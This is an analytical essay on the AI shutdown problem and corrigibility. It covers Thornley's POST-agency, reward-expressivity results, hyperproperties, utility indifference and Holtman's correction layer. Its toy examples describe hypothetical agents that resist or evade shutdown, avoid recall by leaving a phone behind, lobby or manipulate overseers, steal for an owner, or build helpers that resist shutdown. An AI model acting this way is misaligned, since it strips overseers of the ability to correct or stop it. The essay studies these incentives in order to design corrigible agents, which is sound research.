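Byrnes first presented his proposal as a break with earlier work, which he thought had looked for a utility function over future states. A commenter checked the papers and found that they hadn't restricted themselves to future states. Soares and colleagues define their utility function over the agent's first action, an observation and the agent's second action, which together make up a complete history in their three-step model. A paper on the indifference method also defines reward over histories, and one on safely interruptible agents gives a reward at every step. The commenter suggested that final-state preferences were a simplification for thought experiments and had never limited the actual research. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't read the indifference paper and corrected his post.

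Byrnes still thought that Yudkowsky and Soares expected powerful AI to care only about the distant future. Yudkowsky had described a paperclip maximiser as a kind of malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips later. Byrnes also argued that almost everything in the pizza essay is trivially false unless the diner's preferences are about the future state of the world.

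Another commenter disagreed, and thought Yudkowsky meant utilities over whole worlds and how they unfold. For instance, an agent might want diamonds in one age and paperclips in the next. Byrnes counts this as a preference over future states, because what happens while the agent carries out its plan still has little effect on its decision. The commenter also guessed that MIRI had already tried something very like Byrnes's proposal, in more detail, and asked him to write it mathematically for a toy environment. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalise a concept like remaining in control. He was rebutting an argument that this line of research is doomed, and didn't claim to have a plan that works.

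The commenter who checked the papers is right about the mathematics, and this weakens Byrnes's case. Soares and colleagues allowed functions that score complete histories and still found none that met all their conditions, so moving from states to histories is not enough. Byrnes's reading fits the informal arguments better. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a planner treats safeguards as obstacles makes most sense if the planner cares about outcomes the safeguards could block.

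### Preferring only between histories of equal length

Thornley's theorems about the shutdown button also concern agents with preferences over histories, but they assume that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. A simple history target would drop this assumption and penalise tampering. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks an agent that cares about human preferences would be averse to tampering anyway. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found than leave it but, once told to drop it, prefers dropping it to disobeying. Thornley doubts that training can produce an aversion to tampering strong and general enough to rely on.

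In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes a target over histories that doesn't mention tampering. A trajectory is a history that ends in shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". The agent may have almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, but it has none between trajectories of different lengths. In an earlier post on the idea, Thornley looked for motives that keep an agent both useful and easy to shut down, because denying it the means to resist would have serious drawbacks.

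Thornley says an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. An agent that is indifferent between the options will choose whichever one gets a small bonus, but an agent with what Thornley calls a preferential gap will still choose at random. For example, a POST-agent may choose at random between making five paperclips before an early shutdown and three before a late one, and it will still do so if the five becomes six.

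Thornley argues that a competent agent never chooses between running for one definite length of time before shutdown and running for another. This matters because an agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be alarming. Whatever the agent does, it might be shut down early or late. If it gave any length zero probability, no evidence could change its mind. Its choices are therefore between lotteries that cover the same lengths with different probabilities.

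Thornley then assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference between. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your free flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours. You wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, a POST-agent won't give anything up to make a late shutdown more likely. He calls this neutrality. More exactly, if option X is at least as good as option Y given each possible length, and better given at least one, the agent chooses X, regardless of how the two options affect the probabilities of the lengths.

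In his main example, the agent cares only about paperclips and people want to shut it down after one step. By resisting, it gives up one paperclip but makes a second step much more likely.

| Option | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

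An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing it. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives 1 instead of 0 if shutdown comes early, and 3 instead of 2 if it comes late, so the agent allows it.

The argument works whenever resistance takes resources the agent could have used for its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, since resistance takes time, energy or computing power. The argument also applies to provoking shutdown, so a neutral parcel robot has no reason to drop the parcel in the puddle.

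Thornley discusses two kinds of exception. First, an agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Having several ways to shut it down would deal with this. Second, an agent that resists shutdown and survives may take this as evidence that it is powerful, and expect to make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting is then better given a late shutdown and worse given an early one, so neutrality doesn't exclude it. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his illustration, the attempt raises its chance of surviving from 0.1 to 0.1001.

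Neutrality alone doesn't determine how an agent should invest. Suppose one action earns the owner $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. The first is better if shutdown comes early, and the second is better if it comes late. With some further assumptions, Thornley proves a stronger result, Neutrality+. Under it, the agent calculates each option's expected utility given each possible shutdown time and adds up the results, ignoring how likely the option makes each time. The first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes, though it needn't believe this.

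### The objection from completeness

POST violates completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. The standard objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can end up worse off by its own standards. Suppose it has five paperclips with an early shutdown. Because it has no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times, it might swap this for three paperclips with a late shutdown, and then swap that for four with an early shutdown. It now has an outcome it likes less than the one it started with. On this view, a capable agent would fill in the gaps to avoid such losses, and might end up preferring a later shutdown.

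Thornley replies that the agent can choose resolutely, settling on a plan and sticking to it. If it remembers that it gave up five paperclips with an early shutdown, it can refuse four. The gaps do no harm as long as earlier choices constrain later ones.

He also points out that the gaps matter mainly in training. Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over lotteries that cover the same lengths, and he expects the agent to face only choices between such lotteries once in use. This is a good reply to the objection about completeness. But neutral agents also violate independence, as Thornley acknowledges, and this violation has consequences once the agent is in use. Independence is the axiom that a preference between two lotteries shouldn't change when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third.

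He gives an example in which an agent that makes money for its owner is about to see the result of a coin toss. With one result, the agent will earn nothing more and be shut down late. With the other, it will probably be shut down early, but will earn an extra $3 if it isn't. Before seeing the result, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf, but only if the second result comes up. This makes the profitable cases a larger share of all late shutdowns, which raises the expected total given a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33. The expected total given an early shutdown stays at $2. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot.

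Thornley doubts that this will be a serious problem. The agent would no longer want to resist after the toss, so it has to commit itself to resisting in advance, and commitments take resources. However, an AI that can write and launch other programs may not need many. His answer about ordinary helpers is better. The easiest way for a neutral agent to get help is to copy itself, and the copies will be neutral too. To get capable helpers that aren't neutral, it would probably have to train them, and people could watch for that.

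### What neutrality costs and what it leaves out

Thorstad's main complaint is that POST makes agents less useful. In experiments he describes, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, with a reward that encouraged them to make each possible game length occur equally often. The agents did nearly as well as possible for each length. In Thorstad's example, though, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, and the longer game has more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a POST-agent presses it only some of the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

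Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you will wish you had kept the money. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car while you are away. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than save $10 and have a smashed one. A POST-agent has no such preference between a short run and a long one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

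But its owner may well have that preference. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn its owner $1 honestly or steal $2 for her, and will earn her another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance that it is still running is 99 per cent if it works honestly and 1 per cent if it steals, so the owner can expect about $100 from honesty and $3 from theft. The neutral agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more whether or not it keeps running. Thornley's answer is that the owner can shut it down, retrain it to care about not stealing, and repeat this for whatever it does wrong next. That is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, but it works only for mistakes that the owner notices and can survive.

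Neutrality also gives the agent no reason to maintain the off switch. A repair takes resources, and a neutral agent won't spend them if the only effect is to make an early shutdown more likely. So POST does well on the conditions against blocking and provoking shutdown but fails the condition on upkeep.

Neutrality protects only against manipulation about shutdown. A neutral agent won't spend effort talking the overseer out of pressing the button, but it may still deceive her if that gets it more paperclips for each history length.

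Thornley sets aside corrections other than shutdown, and his definition of length makes this quite a large omission. "Shutdown" can mean that the agent has received a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't change the length of the robot's trajectory, only how much it gets done. A neutral robot will therefore still wait for traffic. But a new goal doesn't change the length either. If the owner phones the parcel robot to send it for milk instead, without shutting it down, the parcel doesn't get posted, so the robot is again better off leaving the phone at home. The owner could require the robot to shut down before every change of goal. Neutrality would then cover the change as well, but only if she has no other way of correcting the robot that it would want to block.

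## What a ranking of outcomes cannot express

A history target scores what happens, but whether an AI accepts correction depends partly on what it would do in situations that may never arise. Suppose one parcel robot would turn back if its owner phoned, and another would hang up and keep walking. The owner never phones, so both robots take the same streets and post the parcel at the same minute. A target that scores only these events must give both robots the same score, even though only the first is corrigible.

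Adding probabilities helps a little. Let p be the probability that the owner phones, and let a history score 0 if the robot ignores a call and 1 otherwise. The obedient robot always scores 1, while the disobedient one has an expected score of 1 − p. The gap between them, p, shrinks as calls become rarer, and the two robots tie at p = 0.

A third robot leaves its phone at home. It never receives a call, so it never ignores one and also scores 1. Suppose posting the parcel earns a second point and happens with probability 0.95 if nobody interrupts the errand. Suppose also that p is 0.1 for any robot that carries a phone.

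| Robot | Score for calls | Score for the parcel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys calls | 1 | 0.855 | 1.855 |
| Ignores calls | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Cannot receive calls | 1 | 0.95 | 1.95 |

Making the calls worth 100 times as much widens the gap between the first two robots, but the third still beats the obedient one by 0.095. Soares and colleagues rejected the approach of penalising each way of being unreachable. In every case, a call would not have stopped the robot, but that fact isn't an event in any of the histories.

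### Tasks that no reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study a related question about reward, without corrigibility in mind. Their agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and its policy depends only on its current state. A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from the starting state, with later rewards counting for less.

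A designer might specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories of some fixed length. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the highest value and every other policy has a lower value. It expresses a ranking if the policies' values, or the trajectories' total rewards, follow that ranking. Abel and colleagues prove that for each of these three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses.

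The proof uses a task with two states, visited one after the other, and the same two actions in each. The designer wants the agent to use each action exactly once. The actions earn rewards u₁ and u₂ in the first state, and discounted rewards v₁ and v₂ in the second. The good trajectories earn u₁ + v₂ and u₂ + v₁, and the bad ones earn u₁ + v₁ and u₂ + v₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, u₁ + u₂ + v₁ + v₂, so the good trajectories can't both earn more than both bad ones.

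This failure occurs because the reward has no memory. If the second state included a record of the first action, the reward could depend on it, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple way of constructing richer states resolves the counterexample. Such failures also occur outside contrived tasks. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they found some inexpressible sets in nearly every setting they tried. The proportion of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

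Another of their examples is closer to the parcel robot. The environment again has two states, but the agent can never reach the second. The designer wants action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second. No reward can make this policy better than one that takes action 2 in both, because the two policies differ only in a state that never occurs. That state is analogous to the one in which the phone rings, though Abel and colleagues don't mention correction. Memory doesn't help, since no history contains that state. They also note that one proposed set of axioms for rational preference explicitly excludes preferences like this.

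A reward function can specify the right action even in a state that is never reached. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a simple way to do this, which is to assign a reward of 0 to the desired action in each state and −1 to any other. That includes the state in which the phone rings. But a search that compares plans by their predicted results from the starting state doesn't count rewards in states it never predicts reaching, so it doesn't favor plans that would take the right action there.

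One remedy, which Abel and colleagues consider, is to average a policy's score over a chosen distribution of starting states. If the state where the phone is ringing gets a weight of 0.1, the obedient policy scores higher even if the phone will never ring, because the designer has chosen to count an event that won't happen.

### Being able to go back

Skalse and Abate identify a class of tasks that depend on what remains possible. Their main example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does. They call such tasks modal, after the philosophical distinction between what is the case and what could or must be.

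An ordinary reward depends on the state and the action. A modal reward also depends on the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. This lets the reward depend on which states the agent could reach from its current one. For example, it might give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't get back to the start.

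Suppose the parcel robot must always be able to return to its charging dock. It goes through a door and never tries to come back. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The recorded places and actions are the same in both buildings, but the robot has followed the instruction in the first and broken it in the second. If going through the door is worthwhile only when the robot could return, going through should rank above staying put in the first building and below it in the second. A reward that depends only on places and actions can't reverse the ranking in this way.

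The general theorem has two parts. For any modal reward and any one transition function, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way. But unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward does so for every transition function. The first part is easy to prove, because once the environment is fixed, one can compute the modal reward for every state and action and use the results as an ordinary reward. The second part follows from the definition, since Skalse and Abate call a modal reward vacuous when one ordinary reward would work for every environment. The theorem is therefore less deep than it sounds, and most of the work is showing that the modal reward for a particular task isn't vacuous, as the example of the two buildings does for the charging dock.

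Skalse and Abate don't think the first half helps much. To write the ordinary reward, a designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return, but the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments nobody has mapped. Abel and colleagues similarly prove, for the kinds of task they study, that a reward may exist for each of several environments separately even though no single reward works in all of them.

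Specifying tasks in this way has practical benefits. An agent trained in a simulation and told to avoid unsafe states may go close to them, relying on the simulation to be accurate. If it has to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one, it leaves more room for errors in the simulation. An owner wants a working phone for much the same reason, since she doesn't know in advance whether she will need to call.

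Skalse and Abate also sketch how an agent might learn modal tasks. The agent separately estimates how well it could do at certain side tasks, called affordances, if it tried. Returning to the start is one example. The main reward then depends on these estimates. For the instruction about returning, they multiply the ordinary reward by a number that is zero wherever the agent can't reach the start. For an instruction to stay away from danger, they subtract the value of heading straight for an unsafe state, with a discount factor of, say, 0.7 per step. An unsafe state one step away then reduces the reward by 1, while one three steps away reduces it by 0.7², or 0.49. They haven't implemented the method, but they expect it to work.

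The closest connection to corrigibility is in a footnote to this sketch, where Skalse and Abate concede that their method arguably leaves out one natural instruction, never to enter a state in which the agent could not receive a feedback signal. They say this instruction makes sense only in a setting with more than one agent. A recall depends on what the owner could do, which an affordance doesn't measure because it covers only what the agent could do. The robot would therefore have to model her as well as the streets.

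### Properties of sets of runs

Computer security has dealt with this kind of requirement for longer. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by the set of all its possible runs, called traces. A trace property is a condition one can check on each run separately, such as a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. Formally, it is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, and therefore a set of sets of runs.

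Their standard example is non-interference, a confidentiality policy under which commands from users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance see. Nobody can tell from a single run whether the system complies, because for every run the system must have another with no high-clearance commands in which the low-clearance users see the same things. Some performance requirements are similar. A limit on the average response time within each run is a trace property, but a limit on the average over all runs isn't, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on the other runs.

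None of this work is about corrigibility, but it applies by analogy. "The robot obeys every call" is a trace property. A robot that nobody can phone satisfies it, because none of its runs contains a call that it could disobey. To exclude that robot, the designer must also require that a call is always possible. For any run and any moment in it, the system must have another run that is the same up to that moment, but in which the owner then phones and the robot stops. This requirement relates different runs to each other, so it is a hyperproperty. It is also roughly the reverse of non-interference, because the owner's commands are supposed to change what the robot does.

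Programmers often develop a system by starting with a loose specification and gradually narrowing what the system may do. Clarkson and Schneider point out that this can break a hyperproperty, though it never breaks a trace property, because removing runs can't introduce a forbidden one. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so an observer learns nothing from them. A narrower version that always outputs the secret bit reveals it, though it does nothing the original couldn't do. The same thing can happen to the robot if its specification lets it carry its phone or leave it behind. A search that settles on leaving the phone behind only removes runs, and the robot still obeys every call it receives, but its owner can no longer call it.

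Engineers can state such requirements precisely. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduces logics whose formulas refer to several runs at once, whereas standard formulas refer to one run at a time. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the languages that followed, along with algorithms for checking whether systems meet requirements written in them, monitoring systems as they run and constructing systems that comply. So the never-pressed button doesn't make obedience impossible to define, but it does show that a definition has to compare what the machine does with other things it might have done.

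### Obedience as a fact about the machine

The best reply is that a disposition is a fact about the present. A glass that nobody drops is still fragile, because of how its molecules are arranged. Likewise, the robot that would turn back and the one that would hang up have different programs even while they walk down the street. If the description of a state includes the robot's program, the two histories are no longer the same, and a target can score them differently. Clarkson and Schneider do something like this by adding information to states so that a run preserves facts about the branches the system could have taken.

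The reply is correct, so no theorem about coarse states proves that corrigibility is inexpressible. In the two-building example, adding "the door locks from this side" to the state would let an ordinary reward function assign the buildings different values.

But the disposition has to last. A robot could rewrite its program and restore it before the end, just as an agent could cut its switch and repair it. The target therefore has to require that the description hold at every step, which makes it a history target again.

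Including the robot's program in the description isn't enough either. An obedient robot won't come back when its owner phones if its battery is flat or she has lost her voice. Whether a recall would succeed also depends on the battery, the phone network, the owner and what the robot has told her, so the description must include all of these.

A full list of the robot's parameters determines whether it would obey, just as the position of every atom in 2050 determines whether it told the truth this morning. But the evaluator still has to work out what a robot with those parameters would do if the phone rang, and it might need to consider many kinds of call. If 30 yes-or-no circumstances could affect the robot's response, such as whether it is raining or whether the parcel is nearly at the post office, they combine into more than a billion cases. A good evaluator would look for a general reason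 why the program obeys instead of checking each case, but it would still be reasoning about calls that may never come.

A designer could spare the evaluator this work by adding a label to the state that reads "obedient" or "disobedient", but to keep the label accurate, some other process would have to determine how the robot would respond. Without such a process, the robot may gain from changing the label without changing the program, as it did with the record of the jammed door.

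### Which constraints become rankings

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Critics object that it permits breaking a promise whenever this does slightly more good. A consequentialist can answer by counting the broken promise as part of the outcome and ranking that outcome lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes this as constructing a ranking of outcomes that matches a rival moral theory's verdicts. This strategy works because philosophers now usually take an outcome to include everything that would be true if the agent performed the act, not just what the act causes.

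In 1993, the philosopher James Dreier described how to turn a moral theory into a ranking of outcomes by counting whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids something absolutely, the ranking gives that feature a negative weight that takes priority over everything else. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, for example, an absolute rule against lying becomes an instruction that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

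"Never ignore a call" can go into a ranking in the same way, but a plan evaluator that adds up finite numbers can only approximate the absolute version. Suppose ignoring a call scores −1,000 and posting the parcel scores 1. A plan that adds one chance in 100,000 of ignoring a call lowers the expected score by 0.01, so the robot will choose it if it raises the chance of delivery by 2 percentage points. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in degenerate cases, no single Markov reward ranks all policies as a strict order of priority does. Strict priority isn't obviously better, since a robot that had it would give up any number of parcels to reduce the chance of ignoring a call even slightly.

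Some writers, Dreier and Douglas Portmore among them, have claimed that every moral theory, or nearly every one, has a consequentialist equivalent. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that there are limits. He represents a theory by the options it permits in each choice, where an option is an entire possible world. The theory counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the permitted options are always the highest-ranked ones available. He proves that this holds exactly when the theory meets three conditions:

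- *Agent neutrality*: what is permitted doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every choice includes at least one permitted option.
- *Dominance*: if x is permitted and y is wrong in some choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

Rules about rights often violate agent neutrality. Many people think you shouldn't kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two, but a ranking that only counts killings favours killing the one. Similarly, a ranking that only counts ignored calls favours a robot ignoring its owner's call in order to stop two other robots from ignoring theirs. The usual remedy is to give each agent its own ranking, in which its own violations count for more. Brown objects that this leaves no single good for everyone to maximise. The objection matters for a moral theory, but much less for a plan evaluator, which belongs to one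 machine. The engineering difficulty is that a robot whose ranking counts only the calls it ignores itself can build a second robot to ignore calls for it.

The condition about dilemmas matters when every available plan ignores somebody, perhaps because two people with equal authority have given contradictory orders. A ranking always has a top, so the search still returns the least bad plan, whereas an absolute prohibition would rule out every plan.

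Brown illustrates dominance with a theory that permits any act producing at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96 and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold drops to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes permissible. The option worth 100 is available and permitted both times. No fixed ranking can reproduce this, because whether the option worth 80 is permitted depends on what else the agent could have done.

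The jammed door also violates dominance, though Brown isn't writing about machines. An agent with no reason to seek or avoid correction treats accepting it as exactly as good as the best place it could otherwise reach. With the door open, that place is A, so going to C is wrong. When the door is jammed, C is the best place the agent can otherwise reach, so going there becomes permitted. Accepting correction is permitted in both cases.

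One way out is to count the state of the door as part of the outcome. "C with the door jammed" and "C with the door open" are then different outcomes, so no outcome appears in both choices and dominance rules nothing out. Brown acknowledges a similar escape from agent neutrality but doesn't pursue it. If each agent can choose only among worlds it could really bring about, two agents may never face the same options. Taken far enough, this approach makes every choice unique, so a ranking can reproduce any behaviour, as in Shah's construction.

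Whether a ranking of outcomes can express a constraint depends on what an outcome includes. If it includes only places and events, a ranking can forbid ignoring a call but can't require that a call would have worked. If it also includes what would have happened otherwise, a ranking can do both, but the evaluator then has to work out what would have happened.

### Asking the world model

A planner is better placed to do this than the agents in the theorems. Skalse and Abate object to writing out a modal reward for a particular environment because it takes a detailed model of that environment, and they say a method that needs such a model is arguably not reinforcement learning. But an internal search already has a world model, so it can give its plan evaluator the third input that ordinary rewards lack.

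Suppose the errand takes an hour. For each plan, the evaluator uses the world model to estimate the probability that the parcel gets posted. It then predicts whether the robot would stop if the owner phoned in the first minute, in the second, and so on up to the sixtieth. The robot stops in all 60 cases under the plan with the phone, in 55 if the route includes five minutes in a tunnel, and in none under the plan without the phone. The evaluator can reject every plan that scores below 60, or lower a plan's score for each call that would fail to stop the robot. This distinguishes the plans even if the owner is certain not to call, which no score based only on the predicted events could do.

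To answer the extra questions for three candidate plans, the evaluator makes 180 further predictions. The robot also chooses its response to a call by searching, so each prediction may have to include another search over what to do when the phone rings. If that search also compares three plans, the 180 predictions become 540, and the number grows again if the inner searches include further calls. Evaluating a robot with a simple, fixed response to calls would take much less computation.

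An evaluator of this kind scores plans within a model, not outcomes. Two plans can get different scores even though the model predicts exactly the same events for both, because it gives different answers about what the robot would do if its owner phoned to stop it. This takes such a target outside the simplest version of the anti-naturality argument, which concerns planners that care only about results. It also makes some errors harder to detect. A wrong prediction about delivery times shows up when the parcel arrives late, but a wrong prediction about how the robot would respond to a call goes unnoticed if the owner never phones. Because the search selects for high scores, it will tend to find plans that the model wrongly predicts a call would stop. Test calls would catch some of these errors if the robot responds to a test as it would to a real recall.

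The result also depends on where the model inserts the call. If the model simply has the phone ring, a plan where the robot first persuades its owner never to call passes all 60 tests.

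## Scoring a plan against what would otherwise have happened

An ordinary planner picks the plan a with the highest E[U | a], the utility it expects if it carries out that plan. A counterfactual planner first changes something in the prediction. For instance, it may assume that nobody will press the off switch, or that the overseer will decide whatever she would have decided if the agent had done nothing. The designer of any counterfactual target has to choose where in the world model the change begins, such as where an imagined phone call from the owner starts.

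### Paying the agent for being corrected

The oldest of these methods is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed and Soares and colleagues adapted in their 2015 paper. It gives the agent exactly as much extra utility as a correction would take away.

In their three-step toy problem, the agent finds out between its first action, a₁, and its second whether somebody has pressed the shutdown button. One function, U_N, scores ordinary work, and another, U_S, scores shutting down. The agent's overall utility is

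- U_N if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does.

The compensating term f(a₁) makes up the difference between the two cases:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁].

If a press has probability p, the expected utility of the first action is

p × (E[U_S | press, a₁] + f(a₁)) + (1 − p) × E[U_N | no press, a₁] = E[U_N | no press, a₁].

The score no longer depends on the probability p, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. For the parcel robot, carrying the phone used to score 0.855 and leaving it at home 0.95, but now both score 0.95. The payment also falls when traffic is bad, so a jam no longer makes the puddle attractive.

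But the right-hand side also shows that the agent chooses its first action as if nobody were ever going to press the button. A phone would be useless in that case, so the robot leaves it behind if carrying it lowers the chance of delivery even from 0.95 to 0.949. The robot also has no reason to give a phone to a second robot that it sends in its place. Soares and colleagues proved that their designs fail the condition on successors.

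In *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* (2025), Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto mentions another known fault of indifference, that it strongly encourages an agent to manipulate its own beliefs. Suppose the roads are equally likely to be clear, with a 0.95 chance of delivery, or jammed, with a 0.6 chance. The robot's overall chance of delivery is then 0.775. But it could arrange for its owner to recall it whenever the roads are jammed, perhaps by forwarding her the traffic reports. The absence of a recall would then mean the roads were clear, so E[U_N | no press] would rise to 0.95, and the compensating term would give the robot 0.95 even when she recalled it. The robot would therefore put some effort into setting this up, even though it would be recalled on half its errands.

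The designer can remove this incentive by fixing the button as unpressed in the world model, instead of having the model treat the absence of a press as evidence. In the model, the roads are then jammed half the time whatever the owner does. The payment still has to be exactly right. If the robot overestimates it by 0.01, it has a small reason to seek a recall, and if it underestimates it, a small reason to avoid one. Hudson's 2024 post *Simplifying Corrigibility* calls indifference a fragile, knife-edge solution and says nobody knows how to implement it in current machine-learning systems.

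### Bad bets

An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button will also accept bets on that assumption. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. The bet stays sealed in a container until long after the button matters. The 2015 agent accepts it however likely a press is, because it considers only the case in which nobody presses the button and it gains a paperclip.

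The post goes on to prove that the trouble isn't specific to this formula. It states two conditions about an event, such as a press of the button, that the agent should be indifferent to:

- *Sane pure bets*: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Weak indifference*: if one action does better than another when the event happens, and also does better when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, however the two actions affect the event's probability.

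In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is eloquent and wants peace, so he will probably persuade whichever king he visits to surrender. He charges a fee of 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he is visiting.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
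|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane betting favours the bet on Southland, 0.8 to 0.1. Weak indifference then requires the agent to send the Southland bet to Southland instead, because this saves the fee whoever wins. But if the courier goes to Southland, sane betting favours the bet on Northland, and weak indifference requires the agent to send that bet to Northland, so its preferences form a cycle. The same construction works for any utility function that gives at least two outcomes different values.

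So a designer has to give up one of the conditions, at least in some cases. Thornley's neutral agents satisfy weak indifference, since neutrality implies it, so they make some bad bets. The agent that steals $2 and almost certainly loses the chance of $100 makes a similar bet to the one that bets a million paperclips.

One commenter gave the story a practical reading, in which betting that no shutdown will come is like building factories that would need careful winding down, and betting on a shutdown is like doing work that can stop at any moment without loss. On this reading, an agent can make a bad bet through ordinary work, without anyone offering it a wager. For example, a robot that assumes nobody will recall it might take the front door off its hinges to get a large parcel out, planning to put it back when it returns from the post office. If the owner recalls it to another job when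 it is halfway there, her house is left without a front door.

The same commenter doubted that sane betting is always desirable. Suppose an AI is told to raise human intelligence. It can run careful trials, or release a virus that raises intelligence at once and makes people love the AI. If nobody would press the button in either case, and the virus gets results sooner, sane betting favours the virus. This is a reasonable objection to the condition as a requirement for safety, because two plans can have the same probability of a press for very different reasons, but it doesn't make the million-paperclip bet any better. The post concludes that designers should look for agents that break one of the conditions in limited, predictable ways.

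### Settling up at the moment of the press

In the three-step problem, the agent's reward depends only on its first action. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can compute the balance itself when somebody presses the button, and builds a safety layer for utility-maximising agents based on the same idea.

His example is a car factory that runs for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns it 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't interfere, people will press the button at the end of step six. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the remaining capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed later or earlier.

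In Holtman's simulations, the agent obeyed the button but used whatever lobbying power it had to postpone the press, because each step of delay gained it 10 in reward and a step of lobbying lost it only 2. Holtman then raised the reward for electric cars after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied to bring the press forward. It stopped lobbying only when the reward for electric cars was exactly 2. The designers would have to set this reward before starting the agent, because if people chose it at the time of the press, the agent would lobby them about that choice instead.

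Computing the balance at the press avoids this. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, suppose the press comes after step six. The agent has earned 120 and will earn 190 from electric cars in the remaining 19 steps, when it could have earned 380 from petrol cars. The layer adds the missing 190, for a total of 500. If the agent spends one step lobbying and delays the press until after step seven, it earns 138 before the press and 180 from electric cars afterwards, and the layer adds 180. The total is 498. Whenever the press comes, lobbying lowers the total by the reward from the cars the agent didn't build.

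This also removes the parcel robot's reason to arrange recalls in heavy traffic. A recall on a jammed road now scores 0.6, which is what the robot could have expected from that point, instead of the 0.95 it could expect on a clear road.

Holtman proves that the layer works in what he calls non-hostile universes, and says that his agents satisfy all five of the 2015 desiderata. They also acquire an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, which is an improvement on the 2015 agents but narrower than an incentive to keep every route for correction open. A sufficiently strong attacker can still break the layer. He also mentions his later work, in which an agent meets all five desiderata but is still less corrigible than people would want.

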